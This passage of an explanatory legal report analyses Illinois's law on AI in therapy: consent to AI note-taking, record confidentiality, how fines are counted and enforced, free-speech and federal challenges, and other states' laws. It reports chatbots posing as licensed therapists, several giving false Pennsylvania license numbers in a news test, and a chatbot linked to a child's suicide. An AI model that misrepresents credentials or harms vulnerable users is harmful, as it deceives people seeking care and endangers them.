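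Gilly argues that federal rules require no consent if a provider classifies AI note-taking as "health care operations". Illinois's criminal eavesdropping law does require a patient's consent to a clinical recording, but courts applying it have found implied consent when a person keeps talking after learning of the recording. Gilly objects that patients who need care are not really free to stop talking.

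Gilly is most concerned about patients with psychiatric diagnoses, who often discuss their condition with a general practitioner. Restoring physicians to the Act's list would not protect all of these conversations, because the consent rule applies only to a "therapeutic session". An hour with a psychiatrist would normally qualify. A short appointment to adjust an antidepressant might also qualify, because the Act's definition of therapy includes services that treat mental health. A visit about a sore knee would not, even if the patient mentioned feeling anxious.

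Gilly cites a fall in consent to AI note-taking, from 81.6% to 55.3% when patients learned more about it, to show that the content of a notice matters. The figures come from *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers observed and interviewed 18 clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York, most in internal medicine or primary care, and surveyed 103 of its patients through a commercial research app. Given basic information about the technology, 84 patients consented. Only 57 did after reading about its AI features, how the data would be stored and the companies involved.

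This evidence is useful but limited. The patients answered anonymously, and the survey included hypothetical scenarios, so the figures may not show what people would do in front of their doctor. The sample was also small, English-speaking and highly educated. Lawrence and colleagues cite a much larger evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, covering more than 2.5 million uses. Kaiser used standard notices, such as signs or a verbal explanation, and fewer than 0.5% of patients refused. This fits Gilly's view that patients rarely object when they are told little, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

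The study also exposes a weakness in the Illinois standard. Fewer patients consented when they learned about data storage and corporate involvement, but the Act does not expressly require therapists to disclose either. A social worker's client could therefore receive a notice closer to the study's short version than to its long one. The client could argue that consent without these details is not "informed," but the Act does not settle the point. Gilly compares Illinois, Texas and California against five questions that a good disclosure should answer and finds that none of the three answers them all.

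Lawrence and colleagues also found that 36 of the 103 patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if an AI tool was recording. A client's consent to recording may be of little use to a therapist if the client then holds back.

Illinois's law excludes physicians. The Vermont Legislature's *H.816* (2026) defines consent in similar terms but includes physicians among the mental health professionals it covers.

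### Confidential records

Section 25 bars licensed professionals from disclosing client records and communications "except as required under" the Mental Health and Developmental Disabilities Confidentiality Act, an older Illinois law. Section 25 does not apply to psychiatrists, who remain subject only to the older law.

This duty may be stricter than the older law in two ways, according to Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*. The older law excludes some material from its definition of a record, such as de-identified information and personal notes that a therapist keeps outside the client's file. The new Act doesn't define "records", so it may cover both. The older law also permits many disclosures without requiring them, and the new Act's phrase "as required" could forbid those. A court might instead read the phrase to mean "in accordance with"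 the older law, which would leave most existing practice intact.

Under the strict reading, Section 25 could bar therapists from using AI note-takers that send a session's audio to a software company, because this discloses the audio to an outsider and no law requires the disclosure. But Section 15 expressly lets therapists use AI on recorded sessions with the client's consent, and most such tools depend on a vendor, so a court is unlikely to conclude that Section 25 forbids this use.

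It is less clear who can obtain the transcript once the vendor has it. Under existing Illinois law, a subpoena cannot force a therapist to hand over a client's records without a court order or the client's written consent. NASW-IL warns that no one has settled whether this protection extends to a transcript on a vendor's server. Section 25 may help the client, because a transcript reproduces communications with the therapist even if the therapist does not keep it. But the section does not mention vendors, so a therapist cannot safely promise that the transcript is as well protected as the notes in the client's file.

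## Fines, enforcement, legal challenges and other states' laws

Section 30 applies to both app makers and therapists. It lets IDFPR investigate "any actual, alleged, or suspected violation" of the Act, fine the violator after a hearing, and collect the fine as if a court had ordered it. Fines are the only penalty the Act provides, and it does not expressly let IDFPR order a company to take a chatbot offline. Morgan's promise to "shut that down" therefore depends on fines large enough to have that effect, or on IDFPR's powers under other laws.

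### From complaint to fine

IDFPR may investigate on suspicion alone, but it expects to wait for complaints. Treto told the Daily Herald that his team would handle them through its existing process for reports about licensed and unlicensed people.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Department of Professional Regulation Law* sets out that process. IDFPR must investigate a sworn written complaint if it makes a prima facie case, meaning it has enough evidence to show wrongdoing if nobody rebuts it. Investigators can demand documents and testimony. They could ask a chatbot company for the instructions given to the model and for records of conversations, which are probably the best evidence of what the service is for. Ignoring a subpoena without a lawful excuse is a misdemeanor, and the attorney general can ask an Illinois court to enforce the subpoena.

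Most of that law concerns people who hold a license or claim to. But for investigations and discipline, it also treats any unlicensed "person or entity" that "engages in a licensed activity" as a licensee, so never having applied for a license does not exempt a company. This wording is older than the Act, so IDFPR arguably had some power over therapy chatbots before 2025, though it would have had to show that a chatbot's replies amounted to a licensed activity.

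Before imposing a fine, IDFPR must hold a hearing under Section 2105-100 of the same law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Disciplinary action with respect to licenses; notice; hearing*. The accused must receive the charges at least 10 days before the hearing, may bring a lawyer, and may present testimony, evidence and argument.

IDFPR then sets the amount according to "the degree of harm and the circumstances of the violation". A company whose chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts could expect a much larger fine than one that advertised an AI therapist nobody used. Anyone found in violation "shall pay" a fine, but the Act sets no minimum. When the department disciplines someone under the state's licensing statutes, it must weigh factors such as the number of offenses, earlier discipline, the effect on the people harmed and how vulnerable they were. Those factors are an obvious guide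 for fines under the Act too, though the Act does not mention them.

The fine is due within 60 days of the order. The order counts as a judgment, so if the violator does not pay, IDFPR can collect the fine like any other court debt without first suing for it.

### What counts as one violation

The Act caps fines at $10,000 per violation but does not define a violation. For an AI therapy service with 200 users in Illinois, the maximum fine would be $10,000 if running the service is a single violation, or $2 million if each user is a separate one. IDFPR might also try to count each conversation as a violation, which would raise the maximum to $20 million at ten conversations per user.

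The Act can be read as counting violations in more than one way. Section 20(a) forbids offering therapy "to the public", which suggests that a single offer to everyone is one violation. But the Act defines therapy as a service for "an individual's" mental or behavioral health, which suggests a separate violation for each person. *States Ban AI-Driven Treatments for Mental Health*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the fines as up to $10,000 "for each use". That is a possible reading, but the Act does not state it. When IDFPR announced the law, it repeated the maximum fine but did not explain how violations would be counted.

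Violations are easier to count for therapists. A therapist must obtain consent from each client, so recording five clients without consent most naturally counts as at least five violations.

A single $10,000 fine would be a minor expense for an app maker with investors, but $2 million could close a small company. How well the ban deters violations depends heavily on a question that IDFPR will probably have to answer in its first contested case.

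The fine goes to the department, not to anyone the service harmed. The Act does not expressly let clients sue, but they keep the right to bring an ordinary negligence or malpractice claim. In such a case, a client could cite a violation of the Act as evidence that the defendant was careless.

### License discipline and unlicensed practice

IDFPR can also discipline therapists under the separate statutes that govern each profession. It can suspend or revoke their licenses and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

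Violating the Act is not automatically a ground for professional discipline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Grounds for discipline*, which covers counselors, and its *Grounds for disciplinary action*, which covers social workers, both list violations of "this Act", but the phrase refers to each profession's own licensing statute, and neither section names the AI law. IDFPR would more likely rely on unprofessional conduct, which is a ground in both. For counselors, IDFPR must show both a breach of its professional rules and conduct likely to deceive, defraud or harm the public. For social workers, a breach of the rules is enough.

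IDFPR could use those rules to discipline social workers even though they do not mention AI. IDFPR's *Unethical, Unauthorized and Unprofessional Conduct* requires social workers to ensure that their records comply with "all relevant State laws and rules" and that clients understand how released information may be used. A social worker who gave a note-taking company session recordings without proper consent could therefore face discipline as well as a fine under the Act. Discipline would be harder to justify for one who used software to detect a client's mood but handled the records properly, though the rule's list of misconduct is not exhaustive.

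People who pose as therapists face a second penalty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Unlicensed practice; violation; civil penalty* imposes up to $10,000 per offense on anyone who practices counseling without a license, "in addition to any other penalty provided by law". A section with the same title sets the same penalty for unlicensed social work. Morgan told the House he believed the bill's penalties matched the existing ones, and the maximum fines do match for these two professions.

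### Companies outside Illinois

Enforcing the Act against a company outside Illinois is harder, starting with giving notice of the hearing. IDFPR may deliver the notice in person or send it to the postal or email address a licensee has on file. An out-of-state app maker that never sought a license has no address on file, so personal delivery would be safest.

The company could then ignore the proceeding or dispute Illinois's authority over it. That objection would be weak if the company had paying subscribers in Illinois, and stronger if its free app merely happened to work there. To seize money held in another state, IDFPR would probably need help from a court there. States generally honor each other's court judgments, but the company could argue that this does not apply to a penalty imposed by another state's agency.

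IDFPR does pursue unlicensed companies in other fields. In 2026, it announced action against unlicensed student loan debt relief companies and ordered them to compensate consumers. A company may also comply without being forced to, as Ash's maker did when it withdrew from Illinois.

### The enforcement record

Web and news searches covering the period up to December 2026 found no public complaint, investigation or fine under the Act.

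People may have filed complaints under the Act without the public knowing, because the Department of Professional Regulation Law keeps complaints and investigations confidential and makes only formal charges and orders public. IDFPR publishes its orders in monthly reports such as *December 2025 Enforcement Actions* (2025), which includes an order telling an unlicensed Chicago salon to stop operating. A fine against an AI therapy company would probably appear in one of these reports and attract news coverage, so a confidential investigation is more likely than an unnoticed fine.

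Searches also found no IDFPR rules or guidance on the Act. The department has general authority to write rules for any law it administers, and could use that authority to define a violation or explain how it will distinguish wellness apps from therapy. For now, companies and therapists have to rely for guidance on law firms and on NASW-IL, which supported the law and interprets it broadly.

Illinois has dealt with one large chatbot company, Character.AI, without using the Act. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists. Illinois and other states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, and found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. In October 2026, after Character.AI's owner had entered bankruptcy, Illinois joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general in asking for safeguards on any sale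 of the business, including its users' private conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes both the investigation and the request for safeguards.

Pennsylvania has acted more directly. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that a state task force began looking in February for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and that the state sued Character.AI in May. False medical license numbers were a key part of its case. White's news organization, Spotlight PA, then checked 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and characters on five of the sites gave a false Pennsylvania license number when asked. Because the reporter chose or created doctor characters and prompted them for the number, the test doesn't show how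 often users are deceived. Still, the lawsuit is aimed at false claims to a license, the conduct that Morgan described as his target.

### Attempts to amend the Act

The Illinois General Assembly's listing of the Act showed no amendments as of December 2025. In February 2026, Morgan introduced House Bill 5003, the proposed exemption for clinical studies. The bill's findings describe Illinois as "a leader in responsible health care innovation" and state that research exemptions need not weaken consumer protection. The exemption would cover only the research, so a successful study would not make the product legal to sell.

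### Federal and free-speech challenges

Rinehart, the American Enterprise Institute critic, told the Daily Herald that laws like this one could lead to court battles. He said roughly a quarter of American jobs require some form of professional license, so a large part of the economy is by law "human-centric". States have long had the power to license professions, which helps Illinois defend the Act, but a ruling against it could unsettle many other licensed professions.

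One threat to the law comes from the federal government. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months later, Illinois was among the states increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

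An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override the Act, but it had passed no law on AI therapy as of October 2026, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker. The task force would need another ground for challenging the Act, such as interference with trade between states. That would be hard to establish because the Act treats Illinois and out-of-state companies alike and also applies to humans.

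The free-speech argument is more serious, because therapy is mostly talk. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, a licensed counselor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning counseling intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the counselor. It held that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it more strictly.

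An AI company could cite the case to argue that a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by labeling speech as treatment. The rest of the ruling would help the company much less, because Colorado let counselors express one view to a client and forbade another, while Illinois restricts who may provide therapy, regardless of what they say. The counselor was also licensed, and an app maker is not. Courts have not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as anyone's protected speech.

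The ban on advertising is probably no easier to challenge than the ban on the therapy itself, because the First Amendment does not protect advertisements for an illegal service. A company would have to defeat the therapy ban first.

### How other states' laws compare

The table gives the main provisions of five states' laws as Moen summarizes them.

| State | In force | Main provisions | Penalty |
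|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 7 May 2025 | Mental health chatbots are legal but must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell users' health information or target advertisements using what they type | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or doctor, or offer AI "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care; clinicians may not use it in direct care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
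| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy; limits on their use of AI | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | Close to Illinois's law, including written consent before AI is used on recorded sessions | No dollar amount |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Nobody may advertise or represent AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation |

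Nevada has the highest maximum fine of the four states. If every user counted as a violation, the service with 200 users would face up to $3 million there, compared with $2 million in Illinois, $1 million in Tennessee and $500,000 in Utah. According to Moen, Tennessee is the only one of the four where a person can also sue, under the state's consumer protection law.

The wording of these laws matters more than the size of their fines. An app that stopped calling itself a therapist could comply with Tennessee's law, which covers only what a company claims, but it might still be providing therapy under Illinois's. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" seems to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, while the Illinois definition leaves it unclear whether they are covered. Utah, unlike Illinois, gives companies a legal defense if they file a safety policy with the state, which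 at least rewards precautions.

Vermont passed a law in June 2026 that, like Illinois's, reserves therapy for licensed professionals.

Sources disagree about how many states have laws on AI therapy. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) also names Colorado and Maine among the states that followed in 2026. Moen's survey counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah but neither Colorado nor Maine. It leaves out any law that Moen could not read in an official source, which may explain the difference. "Ban" is also an imprecise term for Tennessee's law, which is a single sentence about advertising.

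### Whether Illinois was first

Illinois was the third state to regulate AI in therapy, after Utah and Nevada, though it is often called the first, for example by Foster. *States Ban AI-Driven Treatments for Mental Health* calls it the second state to ban AI therapy, which fits this order because Utah regulates mental health chatbots without banning them.

Ceriotti and Fowler acknowledge Utah's law and make a narrower claim, that Illinois was the first state to regulate how licensed therapists use AI. Even that is doubtful, because Nevada's law also restricts clinicians and took effect a month earlier. Moen's claim is easier to defend. It is that Illinois was the first state to adopt the strict model, in which nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Rhode Island later copied that structure almost word for word.
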